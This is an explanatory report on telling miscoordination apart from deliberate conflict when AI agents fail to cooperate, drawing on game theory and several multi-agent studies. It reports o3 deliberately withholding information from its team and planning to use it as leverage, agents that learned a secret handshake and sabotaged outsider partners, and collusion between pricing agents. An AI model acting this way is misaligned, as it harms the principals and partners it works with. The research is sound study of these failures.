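# Telling miscoordination apart from deliberate conflict in failed multi-agent interactions

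## Background: how one failed interaction can have several causes

A breakdown is an interaction that ends in an outcome every party likes less than another outcome they could have reached. Many strikes, lawsuits and wars end this way, as does a planned meeting when two friends wait for each other at different entrances to a station. Breakdowns can have different causes. In miscoordination, the parties' choices fail to fit together, although nobody aims at the loss or accepts it for the sake of a goal. In deliberate conflict, at least one party chooses a damaging act or a refusal knowing that it is likely to cause loss. Economists and scholars of war have long tried to tell the two apart, and computer scientists have joined them now that companies let AI systems bargain on their behalf.

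A bakery and a café on the same street, for example, both buy flour from one mill, which sends a lorry only if they book the same slot, Tuesday or Wednesday morning. Each firm, the principal, leaves the booking to a purchasing agent, a program that negotiates and orders on its behalf. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) points out that language models already negotiate contracts and procure supplies for people. By the deadline, noon on Monday, the agents have not booked the same slot, so no lorry comes and both firms pay a local wholesaler much more for the same flour.

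At least six explanations fit that result. One is that the agents followed different conventions. In that case, neither firm cared about the day, but the bakery's agent takes the earliest slot whenever several will do, and the café's agent takes the latest. The lorry would have come if both agents had shared either habit.

Alternatively, the firms may have cared which day they got. The bakery wanted Tuesday and the café wanted Wednesday, but each would have accepted the other's day rather than go without a lorry. Each agent insisted on its own firm's day because it thought that day was the fair choice, and the two demands were incompatible.

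Fear can also cause this failure. Suppose the wholesaler stops taking orders before the mill confirms any booking, so a firm that relies on the lorry gets no flour if the other firm has not booked. Both agents prefer the lorry, but neither is sure the other will book it, so both order from the wholesaler to be safe.

In a more hostile version of events, the bakery's agent announced "Tuesday" and stopped answering because it expected the café's agent to give in before noon. The café's agent held out for Wednesday, expecting the bakery's agent to give in. Both knew the deadline might pass and judged the risk worth taking.

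Malice is another possible cause. In this case, the café's agent was trained in winner-takes-all contests and values a rival's loss for its own sake, so it refused every slot even though this hurt its own firm.

Finally, the two agents may have agreed on Tuesday, but the café's agent then misread the calendar. It assumed the weeks on the page began on Sunday when they began on Monday, so it clicked on the third column and booked Wednesday.

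The clashing habits are a clear case of miscoordination. The gamble and the malice are both deliberate conflict, though only the malice involves a hostile preference. The misread page is a capability failure, meaning that an agent could not understand the game, predict the other agent, or carry out the action it intended. The incompatible demands and the fear are harder to classify because the answer depends largely on what each agent expected of the other, and authors classify them differently.

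### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a program that tells a player what to do at every point where it might have to choose. In the small games below, a strategy is one of two actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, based on everything the player cares about, which need not be money. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, so an outcome with a payoff of 3 is better than one with a payoff of 1, but not necessarily three times as good.

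A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) are the two players' payoffs when the first does a and the second does b, then (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. (Some equilibria consist of random choices.) The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no player can gain unless another loses. Every breakdown is off the frontier by definition, but it may still be an equilibrium, because reaching a better outcome can require both players to change strategy at once.

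How far the players' interests agree matters as much as what they can do. In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn against reading this definition loosely. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric wishes but opposed interests, whereas two teammates who win or lose together have a common interest. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. A breakdown cannot happen in such a game, because no outcome is better for both players than another. Games of pure conflict are also rare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that two players with two actions each can face 144 distinct games, if games are distinguished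 only by how the players rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### Five basic games

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column. The numbers for the first two games come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), who had in mind two companies that train negotiating systems separately and let them meet only after deployment, much like the bakery and the café. The numbers for the other three games come from Dafoe and colleagues.

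**Pure coordination**

| | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Wednesday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players may pick different days even though neither prefers one day to the other. This is a common-interest game with two equilibria, both on the Pareto frontier, and the payoffs give the players no reason to choose one over the other.

**Bach or Stravinsky**

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
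|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the game traditionally called Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They end up at different concerts if both insist on their own favourite, or if both give way. The game is a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several efficient equilibria and the players disagree over which they prefer.

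**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who lose sight of each other while pursuing a stag that neither can bring down alone. Each can keep after the stag or settle for a hare, which needs no partner. If they doubt each other, both can end up taking a hare, although both would rather share the stag. Authors often group the Stag Hunt with games of aligned interests because both hunters most prefer the same outcome. By the strict test, it is a mixed-motive game. If only one hunter pursues the stag, only that hunter loses out, so the two rank the mismatched outcomes in opposite orders.

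**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Go straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes two cars facing each other on a street, with each driver wanting to get to the other's side. If both drive straight on, each believing the other will swerve, they crash. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver gives way.

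**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Two suspects are held by the police, and each can keep silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does (1.5 rather than 1 if the other keeps silent, and 0 rather than −0.5 if the other confesses). If both follow their own interest, both defect and do worse than if both had kept silent. The delivery slot would have the same structure if each firm could gain by cheating on its share of the lorry's cost, whether or not the other firm cheated.

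Each of the five tables has a cell in which both players get zero and both would prefer some other cell. That cell represents the missing lorry, and someone who sees only the zeros cannot tell which table produced them. In the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the zero cell is an equilibrium, so a player who learns what the other did has no reason to regret its own choice. It is not an equilibrium in pure coordination, Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken, where either player would switch if it were sure the other would not.

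None of the tables account for malice or misreading. An agent that misreads a calendar fails to play the game that the table describes. Malice changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose the café's agent subtracts twice the bakery's payoff from its own. In the pure coordination game, a match is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 to it and a mismatch is worth 0, so it will try to avoid the match it would have sought under the original payoffs. A table of monetary payoffs can therefore look like pure coordination even when one player's actual payoffs make it a different game.

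Failure rates alone hide the same distinction. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 1,535 high-stakes stories written around these five games and a sixth without any conflict. Each model played against itself. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 80 per cent of the coordination stories, 77 per cent of those based on Chicken, 57 per cent for the Stag Hunt, and 47 per cent for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. The failures in the last two games had different causes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models fell short because they defected, which was in each player's own interest. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains from a mismatch, and two players who tossed coins would match half the time.

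### Why the cause matters

In the case of the clashing habits, the lorry would have come if both agents had followed a rule such as "take the earliest slot both firms can use". Even a rule might not be necessary. Hammond and colleagues observe that when agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its choice and the rest can follow, because the announcer has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The rule does nothing to stop the malicious agent and may even help it, since the agent now knows exactly which slot to avoid. The agent's owner needs to change its goal or penalise refusal heavily enough that it stops refusing.

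Talk also helps more in some games than in others. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other has a reason to hunt stag, which gives the speaker a reason to do as it said. In Chicken, announcing "I am going straight" also works if the other driver believes it, so the other driver may pretend not to hear or believe it. Dafoe and colleagues propose commitment as a remedy. If one driver can credibly bind itself to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve, but if both bind themselves, they crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bare promise changes nothing, because a player who is sure that its partner will keep a bargain gains by breaking it.

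Cobben and colleagues tested several such remedies on six models by adding passages to the prompt that described an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a mediator, penalties or side payments. Averaged over all the games, every remedy raised the share of good outcomes, but two made outcomes worse in Chicken. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and to 38 per cent with contracts, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this. Because the remedies were only described in a prompt, the results are evidence of how a model responds to a described promise, but little evidence of how two agents would bargain over a real one.

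Incentives also help some models much more than others. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model to work on tasks that required them to share information, and the sender lost nothing by sharing. A small bonus for each truthful answer nearly tripled the output of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that had tended to withhold what it knew. The same bonus changed the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, by about 1 per cent. The remedies did not match the causes perfectly, however, because a written protocol, which offers no reward, also raised o3's output by 83 per cent.

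The cause also affects whether the problem will shrink as AI systems improve. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They say conflict may get worse, because it comes from the agents' objectives, which greater skill does not reconcile.

Measurements so far support the idea that models' ability to coordinate and their willingness to cooperate vary separately, but it is much less clear whether conflict rises or falls as models improve. Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models,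 which suggests that developers' training choices mattered more than capability. Cobben and colleagues likewise found no steady relation between a model's capability and its outcomes. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so the pattern may have changed. On this evidence, a bakery that upgrades its purchasing agent can reasonably hope for fewer misread calendars, but has little basis for predicting whether the new agent will insist on Tuesday.

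## Definitions of miscoordination and conflict

Researchers separate miscoordination from conflict in two main ways. Some call a failure miscoordination if all the agents wanted the same thing. Others classify it by how it came about. By either method, the purchasing agents with clashing habits miscoordinated, but the two methods give different results for many other failures.

### Sorting by incentives

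Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives. If the objectives are identical and the agents still fall short of the best outcome they could reach, that is miscoordination. If the objectives overlap but differ, any outcome off the Pareto frontier is conflict. (They use a further category, collusion, for agents that cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Collusion is not a breakdown, because the colluders get what they want.)

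This makes conflict a broad category that includes wars, lawsuits and the overuse of shared natural resources. One of Hammond and colleagues' milder examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If many assistants did this, diners would struggle to find a table, even though nobody had quarrelled. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people often use "conflict" more narrowly. They chose the word to distinguish these failures from those of agents with the same objectives.

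An observer who knows the agents' objectives can apply this test without knowing what any agent was thinking. The test is sometimes easy to apply to AI systems, because a developer can give every agent in a team the same goal. People rarely share a goal so exactly. Hammond and colleagues point out that two players on a sports team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. If the two collide while chasing the same ball, the collision is a conflict under a strict reading of the definitions.

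Hammond and colleagues add that miscoordination also occurs between agents whose objectives are not entirely identical, so long as they have a substantial common interest. Their example is two self-driving cars on one road. A collision would harm each car far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it, so their goals are close enough to treat as the same. They do not say how much common interest is enough, and their remark makes Chicken hard to classify. Suppose the crash is worth −100 to each driver instead of 0. Both drivers now want above all to avoid it, so their goals are nearly identical in the same sense as those of the self-driving cars. Making the crash worse would therefore turn a conflict into miscoordination, even if the drivers behaved as before.

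Hammond and colleagues don't give incompetence its own category. They discuss it among the risk factors, which are conditions, such as unequal information, that can lead to either miscoordination or conflict. Taken literally, though, their definition of miscoordination covers the agent that misread the calendar if neither firm preferred a particular day, because the two agents then shared a goal and failed to achieve it.

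### Sorting by cause

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton starts by asking why intelligent, rational agents would act in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they need be. The agents in question are artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Clifton uses "costly conflict" to mean the same thing as a breakdown, so the term covers a missed delivery as well as a war. Clifton concedes that this is a limitation of the definition.

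Clifton defines a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. It weights the value of each possible outcome by how probable it thinks the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest total. Such an agent can still be badly wrong about what others will do. Clifton argues that six conditions account for nearly every breakdown between rational agents, and arranges them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

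The tree divides breakdowns into two main branches, equilibrium-compatible and equilibrium-incompatible. A breakdown is equilibrium-compatible if it could happen even when every agent knew the others' strategies, apart from any private information, and chose a best reply to them. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. All other breakdowns are equilibrium-incompatible. The mismatched delivery slots belong here, because either purchasing agent would have switched days if it had known the other's choice.

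Four of the conditions are equilibrium-compatible. One is private information that its holder cannot or will not disclose, so the other side gambles that the holder is weak. Another is the inability to commit to a cooperative outcome, which keeps the two suspects from cooperating. Clifton takes both from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations of why rational states go to war.

Indivisibility is also on Fearon's list, and it is harder to place. Suppose two countries want a holy site that they cannot divide. The site is worth 1 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 0.2. Each country then expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, so whichever one would have to go without the site prefers to fight. A fair lottery would be worth 0.5 to each, and both would prefer it to war, but they may have no way to hold one. (If they can hold one but the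 loser would ignore the result, the trouble is really a lack of commitment.)

Clifton is inconsistent about whether such a war is a breakdown, listing indivisibility as a cause of inefficient outcomes in the appendix but saying in a footnote that rational agents who fight for this reason are not being inefficient. The footnote is right about what the countries expect beforehand, because without a lottery no available settlement gives both of them more than 0.3. But after the war the winner has 0.8 and the loser has −0.2, and both would have done better if the loser had handed over the site without fighting. Clifton's definition compares outcomes after the fact, so the war is a breakdown by that definition.

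The remaining condition compatible with equilibrium is that the agents settle on an inefficient equilibrium when an efficient one was available, as when both hunters in the Stag Hunt take a hare. Clifton thinks this is unlikely among highly capable agents, since they would have to coordinate successfully but on the inefficient equilibrium.

Miscoordination comes under the equilibrium-incompatible branch. Fearon's list omits it because he assumed that states would find an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton says agents miscoordinate when each chooses an action that could have been part of an efficient equilibrium, but the actions are incompatible. Clifton's example is a crash in Chicken. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability p expects a payoff of 1.5p from going straight and p + 0.5(1 − p) from swerving, so going straight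 is better whenever p is above 0.5. If both drivers put p at 0.6, both go straight, expecting 0.9 rather than 0.8, and they crash. Clifton also counts incompatible commitments as miscoordination. In these cases, each side commits in advance to accept only certain settlements, without knowing what the other has done, and no settlement satisfies both.

The last condition is the perceived risk of cooperation-punishers, opponents that punish programs willing to cooperate. Imagine a Prisoner's Dilemma between two computer programs that can read each other's code. Each can also punish the other, leaving it worse off than mutual defection would. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can establish that its opponent will cooperate too, while DefectBot always defects. Two FairBots would cooperate, but a player could still rationally submit DefectBot if it fears an opponent that punishes FairBot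 and merely defects against DefectBot. Suppose a player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection and −2 from being punished. If the player expects to meet a punisher with probability q and another FairBot otherwise, FairBot's expected payoff is (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q and DefectBot's is 0, so DefectBot is the better choice when q exceeds one third. Clifton calls this situation implausible, but the definition of rationality doesn't rule it out.

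Clifton treats conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, separately from the tree. If an agent wants only to harm the other, no outcome is better for both than fighting, so there is no inefficiency to explain. Milder spite matters because it leaves fewer outcomes that an agent prefers to fighting. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, suppose the Stravinsky lover subtracts the other player's payoff from its own. Hearing Stravinsky together is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, hearing Bach together is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and going to separate concerts is still worth 0. It will refuse Bach even if the other player will attend nothing else.

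When an agent acts out of spite, whether a breakdown has occurred also depends on whose preferences count. The malicious purchasing agent got what it wanted when no lorry came, but the café that owned it paid more for flour. Clifton distinguishes conflict that harms AI systems from conflict that harms people. When agents act for principals, the principals bear the loss, so it makes sense to go by their preferences.

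### Whether the list is complete

Clifton argues that the tree leaves nothing out, starting with games in which everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that if players in such a game can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, and can randomise jointly, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. If every equilibrium is inefficient, the players must therefore lack at least one of these abilities. If they do not know everyone's payoffs, private information may be the cause. If an efficient equilibrium exists, the players may have settled on an inefficient one, or they may not be in equilibrium at all. If they are not in equilibrium, either every player chose an action that belongs to some efficient equilibrium, which is miscoordination, or at least one did not, which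 Clifton attributes to fear of cooperation-punishers.

Clifton describes the argument as informal and allows for a few implausible exceptions, but its last step has a more plausible gap. Suppose one hunter in the Stag Hunt goes after the stag and the other takes a hare out of doubt. The first gets −1.2 and the second gets 0, when both could have had 1. This outcome is not an equilibrium, and taking a hare is not part of any efficient equilibrium, yet the doubtful hunter feared being let down rather than punished. Clifton's last step holds only for agents that can make conditional commitments, such as "I will hunt the stag if you will". Hunters who cannot make them fit the tree only if their doubt counts as an inability to commit.

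The conditions also overlap. In Chicken, it is an equilibrium for each driver to choose at random, going straight half the time, since both actions then have an expected payoff of 0.75. Two drivers who play this way crash in a quarter of their meetings. These crashes result from an inefficient equilibrium, but they look exactly like a crash between two drivers who each thought the other would probably swerve.

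A larger omission comes from assuming rationality, which excludes errors such as the misread calendar. Clifton mentions a well-known human error of this kind, the fixed-pie error, in which a negotiator assumes that whatever one side gains the other must lose. An AI system that tried to learn people's preferences from their behaviour could mistake this error for spite. A human investigator could make the same mistake by treating the tree as a complete list of causes for agents that are not fully rational. The list should also include capability failure when the agents are people or language models.

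### Three hard cases

| Breakdown | Verdict by incentives | Verdict by cause |
|---|---|---|
| In Bach or Stravinsky, each player insists on its own favourite | Conflict, or arguably miscoordination | Miscoordination, unless the players were randomising in equilibrium |
| In Chicken, each driver expects the other to swerve, and they crash | Conflict | Miscoordination |
| A team-mate withholds help that would cost it nothing | Miscoordination if the team's goal counts, conflict if its own payoff counts | Outside the tree if the team's goal counts, an inefficient equilibrium if its own payoff counts |

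In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who thinks the other will give way with probability q expects 3q from insisting and 2(1 − q) from giving way, so it insists if q is above 0.4. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to insist or give way, both insist and end up at different concerts. This is a conflict by the definition of Hammond and colleagues, because the players want different concerts. It could also count as miscoordination under their remark about common interest, since each player prefers either joint concert to going alone. For Clifton it is miscoordination, because each player chose a concert that they could have attended together. The exception is the equilibrium in which each player randomly picks its own favourite 60 per cent of the time. The players then miss each other 52 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get if they always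 attended the other's favourite together.

The two schemes differ most clearly on the crash in Chicken, and neither label describes what the drivers did. A driver who put the chance of the other swerving at 0.6 accepted a 40 per cent chance of a crash in the hope of getting its way. It could have swerved instead and been sure of getting at least 0.5. The concert-goers had no safe alternative, because giving way would also have led to a mismatch if the other player had given way too.

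The unhelpful team-mate comes from the experiment by Yadav and colleagues in which ten copies of a model could share information without penalty. The experimenters told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. An agent's own revenue, Rᵢ, depended only on the tasks it completed, so answering a request raised W but not the Rᵢ of the agent that answered. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap.

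If the agents all want to maximise W, they have identical objectives, and Hammond and colleagues' scheme classes the failure as miscoordination. That is an odd word for an agent that has the information, is asked for it and does not send it. If each agent wants to maximise only its own Rᵢ, their objectives differ and the scheme classes the failure as conflict, although no agent's gain makes another worse off. Clifton's tree can accommodate the selfish version. No agent can raise its own revenue by sharing, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to withhold, but it is also an equilibrium for all of them to share, which would leave every agent better off. The tree has no place for an agent that wants to maximise W, understands the rules and still withholds, because such an agent has no reason to withhold.

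The private reasoning that models wrote before acting gives some evidence of why they acted. Yadav and colleagues searched it for explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. They found such plans in 39.3 per cent of the entries by OpenAI's o3 and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025. They conclude that the withholding was often deliberate, and call it sabotage. The evidence for deliberate refusal is fairly good, although they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice instead of producing it. The evidence for a wish to harm is much weaker, because o3 wrote about bargaining chips and negotiation, which suggests that it wanted something in return. In one entry, o3 planned to hold information back so that it could "retain what I need", even though a sender always kept its own copy, so it may have misunderstood the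 rules in that case.

### Sorting by who runs the agents

Organisations that deploy agents need categories they can apply without knowing what an agent intended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, offers these organisations a framework. It uses "miscoordination" for failures between cooperating agents, such as misread messages and botched handovers. In one example, a company's chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight without saying who is travelling or from where. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Agents from different companies may also fill in the same form correctly but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline".

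Reid and colleagues put bad-faith bargaining and the exhaustion of shared resources in a separate category, strategic and incentive failures, which arise between agents whose principals have divergent interests. But they list withholding information as a form of miscoordination, so if one company ran all ten copies of o3, the copies' failure to share would probably count as miscoordination, regardless of what o3 had written about leverage. Their miscoordination category also includes much of what this report calls capability failure. A company can easily apply this classification because it knows which agents it owns, but the classification relies on the assumption that agents with the same owner are cooperating, and o3's behaviour gives reason to doubt that.

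Reid and colleagues warn that agents can no longer tell miscoordination from adversarial behaviour on the open internet, where nobody vouches for an unfamiliar agent. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play. The result shows that the agents were bad at spotting liars, but not how often they would mistake an honest error for an attack. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unfamiliar agent as untrusted, which offers some protection against attackers but also means distrusting a supplier that is merely confused.

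### Deliberate is not the same as hostile

From here on, whether a failure counts as miscoordination or deliberate conflict depends on what each agent knew and accepted when it chose. If both drivers in a game of Chicken go straight because each is almost certain that the other will swerve, they have made a mistake, and the crash is miscoordination. If a driver sees a 40 per cent chance of a crash and goes straight anyway, it has accepted the danger in order to get its way, and the crash is deliberate conflict. No exact probability separates the two, and some cases will be borderline.

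Hostility is a separate matter because it concerns what an agent wants. A union that calls a strike knows its members will lose pay and the employer will lose revenue. The strike is deliberate, but the union may bear the employer no ill will and would call it off at once for a better wage. A hostile agent can also miscoordinate. Suppose that in the pure coordination game, the café's purchasing agent subtracts half the bakery's payoff from its own. A shared slot is still worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to it and a mismatch is worth 0, so it wants the lorry to come. If it then books the wrong day out of habit, its ill will did not cause the loss.

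A payoff table in money or points doesn't show whether an agent was hostile or what it expected when it acted. Adjusting the payoffs for hostility would still leave out the agent's expectations. With the same prices for flour and delivery, the café's agent might book Wednesday because it assumes the bakery's agent will do the same, or because it knows the bakery's agent has chosen Tuesday and hopes to force it to change.

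## Incompatible conventions

An agent that books Wednesday because it assumes its partner will do the same may be following a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in 1969. Lewis saw them as solutions to recurring coordination problems, such as the choice between Tuesday and Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition in full. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold, and if everyone knows that they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on:

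1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone wants universal conformity, so long as at most one person breaks ranks.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have served too: everyone would want universal conformity to that one if at most one person broke ranks.

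Driving on the right in the United States meets all five conditions. The fifth makes a convention arbitrary, since Americans could have driven on the left just as safely. The third excludes most conventions for dividing gains, because people who each want the larger share rank the outcomes differently.

These conditions hold only within a population. Suppose the two purchasing agents' habits were universal in their trades, so that every bakery's agent chose the earliest slot and every café's agent chose the latest. Each trade would have a good convention, and every agent would be competent and want the lorry to come. Yet a bakery's agent and a café's agent would fail every time they met, because each would follow its own trade's convention and expect the other to follow it too.

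An agent may not suspect that its partner has a different habit. Lewis held that people following a convention must know an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated society might believe its language is the only possible one and still be following a convention. Burge's looser view suits AI agents better, since an agent can pick up a habit in training without encountering an alternative.

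### Two ways of making room for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues produced such a clash on purpose. They fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on small sets of examples, one to follow the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind two cars on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driver model output a move such as "maintain speed". A simulation counted as a failure if the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models.

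That difference is far too large to be luck, even with so few simulations, but the comparison leaves its cause somewhat open. Unlike the fine-tuned models, the ordinary models had no special training, and they also shared whatever habits they had. Training on a narrow set of questions and answers might have made both fine-tuned models worse drivers in general, in which case two US-trained models would have blocked the ambulance too. Hammond and colleagues don't report any tests pairing two US-trained or two India-trained models, which would have shown which explanation was right. They say the fine-tuned models often disagreed about which side to pull over to, so a clash of conventions is the most likely explanation. But the models probably didn't follow their rules consistently, since they let the ambulance through 9 times.

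The experiment covers a single traffic situation, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. GPT-3.5 was also an old model when they published. The result shows that training on different conventions can make two models with the same goal fail to coordinate, but not how often current models would do so.

### Self-play and cross-play

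Comparing self-play with cross-play is standard in research on cooperative games. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with a separately trained agent. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used this comparison to study agents that must cooperate with a stranger at the first attempt.

In a toy example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, each can expect 0.1 points. If one lever is worth only 0.9, both should choose it, because it is the only one they can both single out. Choosing at random among the other nine would give each of them an expected score of about 0.11. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose the 0.9 lever. Each pair settles on some lever worth 1 and scores perfectly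 together, but its members fail with a partner whose pair settled on a different one.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints about colour or number. The researchers trained 12 agents with one leading method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. They all had the same goal, a high joint score, and could all play very well. But one agent would hint at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take the hint to mean "play your second card".

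Their remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected score when two strategies play together, self-play training maximises J. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping blue with red. A private code that depends on blue no longer helps, because the partner may see blue as red. Cross-play scores rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play scores barely changed. Adding a training aid that taught agents to judge which of their cards were playable raised cross-play scores to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

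Some conventions survived Other-Play training. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a later method whose basic version uses no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, its agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, whereas Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play, but it lowered scores by about 3.5 points in self-play, where partners could have shared a convention.

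### Reading the matrix

Suppose that a researcher takes agents from two populations, A and B, and records how often each pairing books the same slot.

| | Agent from A | Agent from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from A** | 95% | 10% |
| **Agent from B** | 10% | 95% |

Weak skill is a poor explanation for these invented figures, because it lowers an agent's results with every partner, including its own kind. Suppose that each agent does its part correctly with some fixed probability, whoever its partner is, and that a booking succeeds only if both agents do their parts. If two agents from A succeed 95 per cent of the time, and so do two from B, each agent must be right about 97.5 per cent of the time, and a mixed pair should also succeed 95 per cent of the time. If two agents from B succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, a mixed pair should succeed about 62 per cent of the time, which lies between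 the two self-play figures.

Opposite conventions fit the results much better. If there are two slots and each agent follows its population's habit about 97.4 per cent of the time, agents from the same population match in 95 per cent of meetings and mixed pairs match in 5 per cent. The other 5 points in the mixed-pair rate could come from agents that occasionally adapt to their partner's habit. A more capable agent might still notice that its partner was unfamiliar and ask about its habits, so the matrix rules out weakness at booking but not weakness at handling unfamiliar partners.

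Hostility towards outsiders would also produce a matrix in which agents score well with their own kind and badly with others. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how this can happen by accident. To get varied training partners, researchers sometimes reward new agents for scoring well with each other and badly with existing agents. This is meant to make the new agents find a different way to play, but they can instead learn a secret handshake that identifies their own kind. In a cooking game, one agent puts a plate in an odd place at the start. If its partner picks the plate up, the two cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the agent sabotages the game. The new and existing agents may therefore score badly together even if they cook in much the same way, because one of them is deliberately failing the task.

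Sarkar and colleagues fixed this during training with a method called mixed-play. Each game starts from a position reached by a random mixture of moves with insiders and outsiders, then switches without notice to ordinary play with an insider. The agent can therefore no longer use the handshake to predict whether sabotage will increase its reward. This method requires control over training, so it doesn't help an investigator who has only two finished agents and a matrix.

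The investigator can teach one agent the other's convention and see whether the failure disappears. Suppose A's agent learns that B's agents always take the latest slot. If it lacked only that fact, the mixed pair should now succeed about as often as two agents from B. An agent hostile to outsiders will keep failing.

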